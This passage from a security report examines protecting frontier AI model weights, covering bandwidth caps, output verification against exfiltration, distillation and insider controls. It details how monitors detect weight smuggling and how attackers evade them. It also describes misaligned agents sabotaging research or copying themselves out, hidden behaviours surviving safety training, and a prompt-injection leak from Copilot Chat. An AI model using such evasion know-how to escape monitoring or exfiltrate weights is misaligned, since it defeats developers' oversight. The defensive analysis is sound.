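| The chip resists or detects tampering, including in its computing cores | SR-9 | Open the chip and read data while it is unencrypted |

Every control in the table already exists in SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues only had to specify accelerators in the controls' blank fields and add guidance. The catalogue is therefore adequate here, but developers lack a chip that meets the requirements.

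NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs fall short on the first and sixth rows because their memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's CPU. If an attacker defeats the CPU's protection, the GPU's protection may fail too. A design that relied only on the accelerator would give the attacker one fewer component to exploit.

The sixth row is also difficult for another reason. Suppose a chip runs only approved operations, one of which moves numbers into a temporary buffer while another sends the buffer's contents to the host. Each is harmless in its normal place, but a compromised host could run them in an order that exports the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, and current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They suggest two approaches:

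- The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the need to trust the CPU.
- The developer could combine operations into larger units and verify that no unit, alone or with others, leaks data. This doesn't depend on the chip maker, but it could make the developer's own software much more complicated.

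It is unclear whether either would work for everything a training cluster does, particularly research on a model's internals, where people keep inventing new operations.

The largest difference between the SL5 standard and current products is protection against physical attacks. Commercial vendors exclude these attacks from the threats they promise to stop, so their guarantees do not cover a technician with the right equipment and time alone with a server. A chip that erased its keys when someone opened it would be a better defence. Until such chips are available, a developer has to rely on the building and its guards, which someone else provides if the developer rents space.

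Chip makers need years to add such features. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge developers to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed. They want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

Data centres that only run finished models are easier to secure than training clusters because their software can stay fixed, while researchers on a training cluster constantly change the code. RAND thinks operators could already build its proposed highly secure inference data centres with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

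## Weights leaving through inference and other outbound traffic

Even a cluster whose accelerators met every requirement in the SL5 standard would have to send results to researchers, updates to other sites and answers to customers. An attacker who controls a machine inside the cluster can try to use any of these connections to move the weights out, and an attacker outside can learn a lot about a model through an ordinary customer account.

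### Copying, extraction and distillation

Copying means moving the weight files out, whole or in pieces. The thief ends up with the model itself.

Extraction means reconstructing parts of the weights from the model's answers. RAND cites a 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovered part of a commercial language model.

Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers. The imitator doesn't get the weights, has to pay for the training, and usually ends up with a smaller model that mimics the original. But distillation doesn't require a break-in. RAND cites Orca, a 2023 model trained on explanations from GPT-4.

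Guo and Tomlinson treat extraction and distillation as one attack. This makes sense for monitoring the service, because both involve unusual queries, but they cause different losses and different controls apply to them.

| Loss | What leaves the system | Existing controls that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Weight files or pieces of them | SP 800-53's SC-7(10) and SC-7(21); ISO/IEC 27001's 8.12 on data leakage |
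| Extraction | Answers to carefully chosen queries | EN 304 223's controls on attacks through an API; SP 800-218A's rate limits during development |
| Distillation | Ordinary answers in large numbers | The same rate limits; SP 800-53's general monitoring controls, if the developer applies them to customers' queries |

The controls get weaker further down the table. SC-7(10) covers exfiltration, which means moving data out without authorisation. It hardly applies to distillation, however strictly a developer reads it, because paying customers are authorised to receive the model's answers.

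### From "prevent exfiltration" to a hardware cap

SC-7(10) requires an organisation to "prevent the exfiltration of information" and to test its defences at a frequency it chooses. That frequency is the only part of the control the organisation fills in. SC-28 lets a developer list "model weights" as information to protect, but SC-7(10) does not, so the developer has to specify the weights in its own policies.

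NIST's discussion of the control lists techniques an organisation might use. It can check that traffic follows the expected format, disconnect interfaces it doesn't need, look for malware contacting its controllers, and monitor for steganography (data hidden inside innocent-looking data). It can also compare the volume of traffic with what it expects, which is the closest of these techniques to a limit on volume but detects a large transfer without stopping it.

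Taken literally, the control requires perfection. In practice, an organisation chooses some techniques, and a weak choice can satisfy the control as well as a strong one. The same is true of control 8.12 in ISO/IEC 27001.

NIST's baselines omit SC-7(10), but FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* adds it to the Class D baseline, without guidance or fixed values. In the same family of 139 controls and enhancements, SC-5(2) covers bandwidth, but only as a defence against floods of traffic that could take a service down. SC-6 allows quotas to keep resources available. Neither requires an organisation to limit how much data leaves.

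Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 standard keeps NIST's text and adds guidance calling for "physical bandwidth limitation" on traffic leaving a weight enclave. Because hardware enforces the cap, it holds even if the attacker controls the software and nobody has noticed the theft. The standard still requires monitoring, traffic analysis and incident response, but the cap limits the loss if all of them fail.

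The standard leaves each developer to set the cap, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take them unacceptably long. For SL4, RAND suggests that all network connections out of a protected set-up should together carry no more than about 5% of the size of the weights in a year, but it says this threshold needs more research.

### Inside the weight enclave

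The enclave comes from another SP 800-53 enhancement, SC-7(21), which requires an organisation to isolate chosen components that support chosen functions. Thiergart and colleagues choose weight enclaves as the components, and the functions are the work that needs direct access to weights: training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals. Everything else happens outside the enclave, on a wider SL5 network that has no connection to the outside world, so stolen weights would have to cross two boundaries.

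A cap of 5% a year is very tight. For a 1 TB model it allows 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB a second. A token takes up about 2 bytes, so the enclave could send out roughly 800 tokens a second for all its users together. The standard offers several ways to save bandwidth:

- Put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave.
- Remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.
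- Combine results, or send only the parts that people need.
- Have the protected model write high-level plans for experiments, and let less capable models outside carry them out.

Training across several sites is much harder to fit under a cap. The gradients that accelerators exchange can be about as large as the model, so sending one full set out of the enclave could use up 20 years of a 5% annual allowance. The standard requires each enclave to stay within a single facility, bans direct network links between enclaves, and requires larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some distributed training could work if staff carried gradients between sites once a day, but they list the problem as an open question.

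Carrying disks also bypasses the cap, which applies only to network traffic. Someone can carry a complete model out of the building on a disk, so the model's security depends on whether the disk is encrypted, who holds the key and who approved the transfer.

### RAND's limits for researchers

At SL3, RAND would let approved researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, as long as the server limits what comes back. In its example, one interface only accepts code and data, and another returns at most 400 KB an hour. It also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, about 50 such accounts, and total yearly output of less than 1% of the size of the weights.

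These numbers are inconsistent with each other. The table applies them to a 1 TB model that stores each weight in 16 bits. The last column gives the time to move a 250 GB copy, which keeps only 4 bits of each weight. RAND recommends assuming copies of this kind because they still perform decently.

| Limit | Data in a year | Share of the 1 TB model | Time to move 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interface at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 71 years |
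| One account at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 21 years |
| Fifty accounts at 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 5 months |
| SL3 ceiling of 1% a year | 10 GB | 1% | 25 years |
| SL4 ceiling of 5% a year | 50 GB | 5% | 5 years |

The hourly limit is well within the 1% ceiling, but a single researcher who used the whole monthly quota would exceed the ceiling, and fifty would exceed it sixty times over. The quota is also more than three times what the 400 KB-an-hour interface could deliver in a month. RAND describes 400 KB an hour as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 890 bits, or 110 bytes, per second, so RAND may have meant bytes.

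Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire for five months, but an attacker who took over the system that issues accounts wouldn't need their cooperation. A developer that wants to keep to 1% therefore has to cap the total as well as each account. Shared equally, 10 GB a year gives each of the fifty about 17 MB a month, which is plenty for text and graphs but not enough for large recordings of what happens inside a model.

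As a safety margin, RAND also advises assuming that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its actual size, because part of a model may be useful on its own and thieves may find better ways to shrink a copy. On that assumption, a thief would need to extract only 100 GB to steal a 1 TB model, which would take two months with all fifty quotas and two years under the SL4 cap.

SL4's limit is higher than SL3's (5% versus 1%), but it covers every network connection, including the public service, while SL3's applies only to some interfaces. Both limits depend on the weights being large, and RAND warns that rate limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

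### The dispute over rate limits

RAND's experts strongly disagreed about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. RAND does not report which systems each side had in mind, but both could be right about different ones. A low cap is feasible for a training cluster, which mostly sends out logs, measurements and the occasional finished model, but it would interfere with a service whose purpose is to send data to millions of customers.

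Anthropic has introduced limits of this kind, which it calls "egress bandwidth controls", as part of the "AI Safety Level 3" protections it activated with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This level belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is separate from RAND's SL3. The security measures also include two-party authorisation and controls on software changes. According to Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, the bandwidth limits are meant to prevent anyone from stealing the entire weights. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights without detection.

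Anthropic designed these measures against non-state attackers, so a developer can evidently start limiting outbound traffic before reaching RAND's SL4. The US government's guidance is more tentative. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic through their gateways, but they don't recommend a specific limit.

### Why a public service breaks the cap

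Thiergart and colleagues say their cap works only if the model is "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Otherwise, a developer needs other controls.

The assumption fails for a large public service. OpenAI (2025) reported that its API platform handled 6 billion tokens a minute. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) gives the same figure from chief executive Sam Altman's announcement on 6 October 2025, up from 200 million in 2023. At 2 bytes a token, this comes to about 17 TB a day. The count combines customers' questions with the model's answers, and questions are often much longer. Even if only a tenth of the tokens were answers, the service would send out about 1.7 TB a day, more than a complete 1 TB model. At that rate, it would use up an annual allowance of 5% of the model's size in about 42 minutes.

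This figure probably overstates the danger, because OpenAI runs several models and an attacker could not replace every answer with pieces of a weight file without customers noticing within minutes. Data hidden in normal-looking answers is harder to stop, since no cap can separate it from ordinary traffic.

Splitting the service among many sites, each with its own cap, would help somewhat. With a hundred equal sites, each would send out about 17 GB a day, so an attacker in one would need at least two weeks to move a 250 GB copy. This protection disappears if the attacker controls many sites at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react.

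The SL5 standard avoids the problem by excluding public services. It is mainly meant for a laboratory whose models do AI research internally, on a network with no publicly accessible parts. A company that also wants to sell its best model to the public needs another defence. Confidential computing would make the server harder to take over, but the server would still have to send answers to users outside the network.

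### Checking answers against a trusted copy

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking that the service's answers are the ones the model would really have produced. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one with the help of a random number generator. The generator starts from a number called a seed. In principle, the same model, question and seed always give the same answer, so any difference could be a sign of tampering. The check has three steps:

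1. A gateway logs every question and answer, with the seed and the versions of the model and software.
2. An isolated server, which the attacker has not reached, reruns a random sample of the logged questions on a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates significant differences.

The sample has to be unpredictable, or an attacker could tamper only with the answers that won't be checked. The trusted server can process a finished answer in one pass, typically three to ten times faster than generating it, so the check takes much less compute than running the service twice. But the check requires another copy of the weights.

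The main difficulty is that the outputs of honest servers also differ slightly. Accelerators round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition, which changes with the number of requests they process together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. The method therefore estimates how likely an honest server is to have produced each token with that seed, and flags the unlikely ones. To avoid being flagged, an attacker has to hide data within the small differences that honest servers produce.

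Rinberg and colleagues tested their method on open models with up to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information an attacker could smuggle out undetected to less than 0.5%, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1 TB model that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false alarm rate is less certain, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1% and the introduction as 0.01%. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

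The 200-day estimate also depends on the size of the service and the quality of copy a thief will accept. At the same traffic, a 250 GB copy would take about 50 days. If the service sent out 1.7 TB a day, as in the estimate above, the same copy would take about a month. That is still much longer than a few hours, and it gives a security team time to respond if something else alerts them.

The method assumes that the attacker can neither read nor change the verification process, that the logs are tamper-proof, and that no message leaves without a matching question. It also assumes there are no side channels, such as patterns in the timing of answers. Rinberg and colleagues see the method as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5, to be combined with other defences.

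### What the checks catch and miss

Even rare false alarms become a problem when a service answers questions all day. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that honest servers and the trusted copy disagreed on only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, but that between 41% and 87% of complete answers, depending on the model, contained at least one disagreement. An alarm for every disagreement would be useless because it would go off for so many honest answers.

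Their alternative accumulates evidence over many answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain a suspicious disagreement, meaning one where the trusted copy had a clear favourite and rounding is an unlikely explanation. The monitor then starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious disagreement and 0 if it does not, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers do, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5, the maximum the method allows for that q. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If one honest answer in ten is suspicious, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so honest traffic gives the score no tendency to grow. Four suspicious answers in a row would take the score from 1 to over 900.

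The monitor runs seven versions of this calculation, with different definitions of a clear favourite, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever triggers an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. This guarantee holds only while the mix of questions, the model and the software stay as they were when the developer measured q. A developer that updates its software every week would have to measure q again after each update.

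Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models. For each setting, they drew 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers from their data. They simulated one attacker who did not know the seed and a stronger one who did and could therefore make changes look more like rounding errors. The stronger attacker tried three smuggling rates, from about 0.007 to 0.047 bits per token.

| Model | Unknown seed: streams caught | Typical answers before alarm | Known seed: streams caught at the low, middle and high rates |
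|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor raised no false alarms in any setting. The researchers also tested the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. It flagged at least 98% of the honest streams and none of the attackers who lacked the seed. The comparison is slightly unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine results over time, but it shows that a developer cannot use their rule as an alarm as it stands.

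The results for attackers who know the seed are less reassuring. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Honest servers disagreed with the trusted copy three to four times as often on these models, which makes an attack harder to detect. The researchers caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. But RAND describes such designs as common, so a frontier developer should probably plan for the weaker results. The weaker protection against attackers who know the seed also suggests that it is worth keeping the seed away from the machine that holds the weights, perhaps by having a separate component choose each token.

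At 0.03 bits per token, the highest rate that went unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the example service would leak about 3 GB a day, so a 250 GB copy would take two and a half months. A real monitor would check far more than 250 answers in that time and might detect the attacker, but the experiments did not test this.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that these rates may be slow enough to prevent bulk theft of weights but not theft of small secrets. Even at the lowest rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 40,000 tokens. Keys that decrypt stored checkpoints should therefore not be kept on inference servers.

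### When the answers are genuine

Output verification does not protect against extraction or distillation, because the attacker uses the answers that the model is supposed to give. A cap based on the size of the weights does not protect against them either. An imitator could collect a million answers of 1,000 tokens each in about 2 GB of text, which is about 0.1% of the example service's daily output and would fit within even the SL4 cap. Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because others could use them to distil or reverse engineer the model.

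A developer can make extraction harder by returning only text to customers, which reveals less than also returning the model's score for each possible token. RAND allows either kind of interface at SL3. It also warns that code run through researchers' interfaces can leak weights without copying them directly, because someone can run a harmless-looking function many times and combine the results.

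Distillation is harder to prevent because the imitator wants the text itself, so a developer mostly has to rely on spotting suspicious customers. At SL3, RAND asks developers to detect and block queries that look like distillation, and to suspend the account in severe cases. RAND also asks them to analyze all of a user's sessions together, and to monitor across all users to catch an attack spread over many fake accounts.

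RAND also recommends limiting how fast each account can use the model, and estimates that even at 100 tokens per second, extracting all the weights would probably take months. At 2 bytes a token, one account would actually need about 160 years to extract 1 TB, but a thousand accounts would need about two months, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the developer can recognise accounts controlled by the same attacker.

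Evidence on how often imitators do this is thin. Guo and Tomlinson describe large-scale, automated querying to clone specialised models, and cite cases that Anthropic flagged. They also describe an AI gateway that tracks and limits each customer's token use. Developers already have these functions for billing and load balancing, so they can use them for security without new hardware. It is harder to decide whom to block. A company that tests a model on a million documents may look much like one that is collecting training data, and a threshold low enough to catch a patient imitator would also block some of the developer's best customers.

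RAND considers its AI-specific measures less reliable than most of its others and expects its recommendations on them to change quickly. For sufficiently capable models, it advises against any separate API that bypasses the limits or monitoring. This advice is still easy to apply and would rule out giving a large customer an unmonitored connection.

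## Insiders with access to weights

A cap on outgoing data slows anyone trying to send weights over a network, but a developer also has to decide which of its staff can open the files. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop them. Existing standards include many controls on staff, most of which help an employer decide whom to trust. That is only part of the problem when hundreds of trusted people run software on the weights every day.

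### What the standards already offer

The table sets SP 800-53's main insider controls beside the closest ones in ISO/IEC 27001.

| Subject | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001 | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | PS-3 (all baselines): screen people before they get access, and rescreen them under set conditions | 6.1: background checks before hiring and afterwards, in proportion to the risk | How deep the checks go and how often to repeat them |
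| Separation of duties | AC-5 (moderate, high): identify duties that different people must hold, and set access to match | 5.3: keep conflicting duties apart | Which duties conflict |
| Dual authorisation | AC-3(2) (no baseline): two people approve certain actions | No direct equivalent | Whether copying weights is one of those actions |
| Insider threat programme | PM-12 (outside the baselines): a programme with an incident team from several disciplines | No direct equivalent, though 6.8 covers reporting and 8.16 covers monitoring | Which behaviour to look for |
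| Departure | PS-4 (all baselines): disable access, recover property, hold an exit interview | 6.5 and 6.6: duties that outlast the job, and confidentiality agreements | What a former employee may still know |

FedRAMP applies the SP 800-53 controls to the staff of the cloud service under assessment. SP 800-218A lists multi-party authorisation among its options for protecting weights, but says little about staff beyond their roles and training.

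Screening can catch a false CV or a criminal record, but it is much weaker against recruitment after hiring. RAND describes how a foreign intelligence officer can recruit an employee without revealing who they work for. If the employee thinks the company is too secretive, the officer can pose as someone who wants more transparency. The officer can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report the employee for it. For top-priority state operations, the experts gave the highest feasibility score to bribery, extortion and placing an agent among job applicants.

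SL3 therefore adds extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or sensitive systems. Every employee also has a background check and learns how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study in which people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40% of convicted employee theft cases. This makes reporting worth encouraging, though people may notice too late to prevent the theft.

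### Known cases

The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights involved outsiders who had received the files legitimately, or people close to them. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. Mistral's chief executive blamed the January 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. Screening their own staff would not have helped either company, but offering a service that answered queries without handing over the files might have.

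The best-documented case inside a large technology company involves know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a February 2025 US Department of Justice indictment alleging that a Chinese national at a major American technology firm uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a company. RAND cites a case outside AI, in which a Motorola software engineer was sentenced to four years in prison for stealing trade secrets.

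None of these cases involves an employee copying the weights of their own company's frontier model. Few cases are public, so this is weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

### Computing on weights without copying them

Almost none of the people who test, fine-tune or study a model need a copy of its weights. Testers need the model's answers, engineers who fine-tune it need to know whether training is improving it, and researchers who study its internals need measurements.

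Ordinary permissions cannot allow a researcher to use model weights but prevent the researcher from copying them. A program that loads the weights needs permission to read them, and it usually runs under the researcher's account. Another program running under that account can use the same permission to copy the weights. AC-6 (least privilege) can reduce the number of accounts with this permission, but the remaining accounts can still make copies.

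Dual authorisation also works badly if a developer applies it to everything. A research team may start thousands of jobs a week, and a colleague who has to approve each one will soon stop checking them. Dual authorisation suits rare actions, such as copying a complete model, but only if ordinary work no longer requires the ability to copy one.

### RAND's permitted interfaces

At SL3, RAND requires every route to the weights to meet at least one of three constraints, which a developer's security team may tighten or extend.

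Staff can work with the model only through functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For ordinary use, the function takes text and returns text. Fine-tuning needs two functions. The first takes input data in numerical form and returns the results from the model's final layer. The researcher compares these with the results they want and works out the gradients, which indicate how the output should change. The second takes those gradients and passes them back through the model. This lets the researcher control the training signal without seeing the weights.

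The review has to catch functions that leak the weights only through repeated calls, such as one that returns a single weight at a time. RAND also warns against letting engineers supply their own loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors during training) and see the result, because someone could write a "loss" that equals a chosen weight and repeat this for each weight.

Letting insiders run arbitrary code behind an output cap suits experiments that nobody could have reviewed in advance. RAND is inconsistent about how many people should have this access, giving 50 accounts as an example in one place and a limit of 100 people in another. The number matters because each person's output quota adds to the total that could leak.

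In an **isolated room**, engineers can do anything with the weights on a computer or network with no outside connections, and guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves. This is the most flexible arrangement, but it costs more and is hard to scale. It relies on people being unable to take much information out by memorizing it or writing it down. RAND expects it to become harder to tell whether someone is carrying a digital device.

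A developer might divide its work like this:

| Task | Suitable interface |
|---|---|
| Testing answers | Reviewed functions |
| Fine-tuning with a new training signal | Reviewed functions |
| Trying a new way to study the model's internals | Output-capped code, if the results are small |
| Investigating a fault that requires reading the weights in memory | Isolated room |

### Full copies and common tools

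Some work requires a complete copy of the weights, such as opening a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each instance of copying, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, and that they fix the number of copies in advance. It also recommends that the developer keep the copies under the same access controls, and monitor and record the process. The developer could implement much of this through AC-3(2) by listing "making a full copy of model weights" as an action that needs two approvers, and then adding the executive as a required approver.

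A person who can change the software that enforces approval alone can bypass it, so SL3 requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code and allows no override. SL4 also requires at least 24 hours between proposing and submitting a change, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers cannot make a change overnight.

These rules would disrupt common research habits, because many popular tools give full access to the weights. A debugger, for instance, can display the memory of a running program. PyTorch, a widely used software library for building models, can load a checkpoint into an ordinary program, and one more command saves it elsewhere. Tools for studying a model's internals often let researchers read every layer directly.

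Researchers could still use such tools in the isolated room or behind an output cap, but not on a research server with a normal network connection. At SL4, devices with access to the weights may run only trusted applications, and RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software.

### How many people should have access?

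RAND's experts disagreed about whether to reduce access to the low tens of people. One argument for a cut is that each additional person adds risk. Suppose each person who can copy the weights without help has a one in a thousand chance each year of stealing them, because of bribery, threats or their own choice. If these chances are independent, the risk that at least one person does so within a year is about 2% for 20 people, 10% for 100 and 39% for 500.

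But by the same model, a developer may gain more from requiring a second approver than from drastically cutting the number of people with access. With 50 people who can each copy the weights alone, the yearly risk is about 5%. If copying them takes two of those people, the risk falls to about 0.1%, far below the risk from 20 people who can act alone. Cutting staff also leaves a handful of people to handle every fault at any hour, and gives an intelligence service fewer targets to study.

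The independence assumption is too optimistic when the attacker is a state, which can recruit two people or trick one approver with a plausible request. I think the low tens is a sensible target for the number of people who can make copies, and RAND suggests a limit of 20. For people who only use reviewed functions, the quality of the functions matters more than how many people use them.

### Sensitivity levels in the SL5 standard

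The SL5 standard classifies people as well as systems. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* describes five sensitivity levels for people, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on their access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| | SenL-1 | SenL-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and their references |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |
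| Obligations | Standard confidentiality agreement | Special handling rules and restrictions after leaving |
| Rescreening | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |

The levels between them scale accordingly, and SenL-4 includes the same kind of interviews as SenL-5. The rescreening intervals come from the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which fills in the blank that PS-3 leaves for them. A move to a more sensitive role or a warning from continuous monitoring also triggers a new check. Even the 13-month interval is longer than the six months RAND suggests for SL3, although continuous monitoring may make up for some of the difference.

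Critical operations on protected models need two people's authorisation. Staff may process or store protected information in areas called "Red Zones". Entering one without an escort requires SenL-5, the highest clearance, and two-person integrity, meaning that two authorised people must be present, each able to see what the other does. All hardware and access points for the SL5 network are inside Red Zones, including those in remote offices. Read literally, this means nearly every researcher on the network would need SenL-5 or an escort, which leaves little use for the lower levels. The SL5 Task Force sets out the detailed rules in a separate framework.

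For staff with direct access to weights, SL4 in RAND's scheme follows a different model, the US programme that checks the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. The SL4 version would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

### What a private employer may check

The SL5 Task Force calls its sensitivity levels the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance. The government can investigate people using its own legal powers and records, whereas a company depends mostly on public records, references and what the applicant agrees to disclose. The Task Force is therefore developing two routes. One is a formal partnership that would use government investigators and give the strongest assurance, but may need new legal authority. The other is the sensitivity levels, which work without the government but would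 benefit greatly from its information.

It remains unsettled whether private vetting is enough for SL5. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* also lists legal obstacles to monitoring in California and Illinois. California law restricts background investigations and gives employees rights over the personal data that employers collect. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which affects biometric door locks.

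US federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff, and it generally forbids them to reject permanent residents for not being citizens unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. A government contract could therefore change what a developer may require of applicants as well as what it can find out about them. The Task Force has not settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, which is a serious problem for companies that recruit researchers worldwide.

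### AI agents as insiders

The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* goes further than Guo and Tomlinson, who count AI agents as insiders, and treats misaligned or compromised models, which may try to sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a distinct form of insider threat. Several of the standards' insider controls do not carry over easily:

- PS-3 applies to individuals, and an agent has no past for a background check to examine. Testing is the nearest substitute, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which standard safety training failed to remove a hidden behaviour from a model.
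- AC-5 separates duties between people with different interests. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, both may have the same flaw.
- AC-3(2) needs human approvers to be useful here, and the developer has to include copying weights among the actions they approve.

Least privilege works better for agents because AC-6 already applies to programs. An agent that runs under its user's account can do whatever the user can, so a developer should give it a separate account with narrower permissions. Reviewed functions also need call limits, because an agent can repeat a request millions of times.

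An agent can leak secrets even if nobody in the company is disloyal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used planted instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, reveal source code and access keys from private repositories. An assistant that can search a whole codebase may also show one team's secrets to another. The SL5 Task Force proposes running AI models' experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, which keeps an agent's code away from the weights. Companies would still need to check what the agent does with its other permissions.

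### What people carry in their heads

Employees without access to the weights may still know how to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights", a term that includes ways to design, train and run models more efficiently. It is valuable because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method doesn't give a thief a working model at once, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards if they have the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

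Weight controls offer little protection against the theft of insights. An engineer can explain some of the most valuable methods in conversation, which a cap on network traffic does not prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal insights, six of them specific to insights. These include questioning staff in apparently innocent conversations, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees, who may not realise that what they know is secret. Their experts rated learning from former employees as feasible even for amateurs.

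Existing standards cover confidentiality agreements and exit interviews, which are the obvious starting point. Both depend on people recognising and keeping secrets, and California law generally does not let employers stop researchers from leaving for a competitor.

As their main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing knowledge so that no one has all of it. At their level 2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may enter each compartment, and level 4 adds encryption between compartments. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, staff work on the secrets only at approved sites, and travel restrictions apply. The measures also include living quarters on site.

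Research often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams, so these measures could slow the work they protect. The experts mostly agreed that strong security requires strict measures, and that these have significant drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks for a particular organisation.

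## New overlays for AI data centres and developers

Under the existing standards, each developer has to work out for itself how to restrict staff, cap outgoing data and secure its accelerators. Several groups are now trying to write shared guidance, mostly as overlays on SP 800-53. The SL5 standard is the furthest along. NIST's own overlays for AI are behind schedule, and two other efforts presented at a NIST workshop in July 2026 appear to have no public text.

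### How to write an overlay

The writer of an overlay can add or drop a baseline's controls, fill in their blanks, change their wording, or add guidance on applying them to a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) also allows overlays that select controls directly from the catalogue instead of starting from a baseline.

NIST's outline for its AI overlays, from January 2026, has three steps:

1. Match the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI to the SP 800-53 controls that counter them.
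2. Identify the controls that the organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

Each entry names the control, the stages of a model's life it applies to, any assumptions behind it, how it is tailored and the relevant attacks. The entry for AC-6 (least privilege), for example, keeps NIST's wording and adds guidance that organisations should consider giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents their own identities, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

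NIST's outline has 11 sample entries. All of them add guidance, but only one fills in a blank (when to scan for vulnerabilities) and none changes the text of a control, although the format allows much more than added guidance.

### Why not write a new standard?

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for writing the SL5 standard as an overlay: high-security organisations have long used SP 800-53, those that already follow it can adopt an overlay easily, and an overlay shows only what it changes. NIST also cited familiarity when it proposed its AI overlays, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation adds that without overlays, developers either treat a training cluster like an ordinary data centre or improvise controls, which outsiders cannot assess consistently.

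Others have proposed something new instead of an overlay. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, pointed out that AI had no equivalent of SP 800-53 and recommended that NIST or an industry body write a catalogue of controls for frontier AI. They wanted it to cover safety as well as security, which an overlay on a security catalogue would do badly. RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres starts from the architecture rather than from controls, and works down to the circuits. This suits a new building with one fixed purpose but offers little to a developer that has to improve the clusters it already runs.

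### The SL5 standard as a whole

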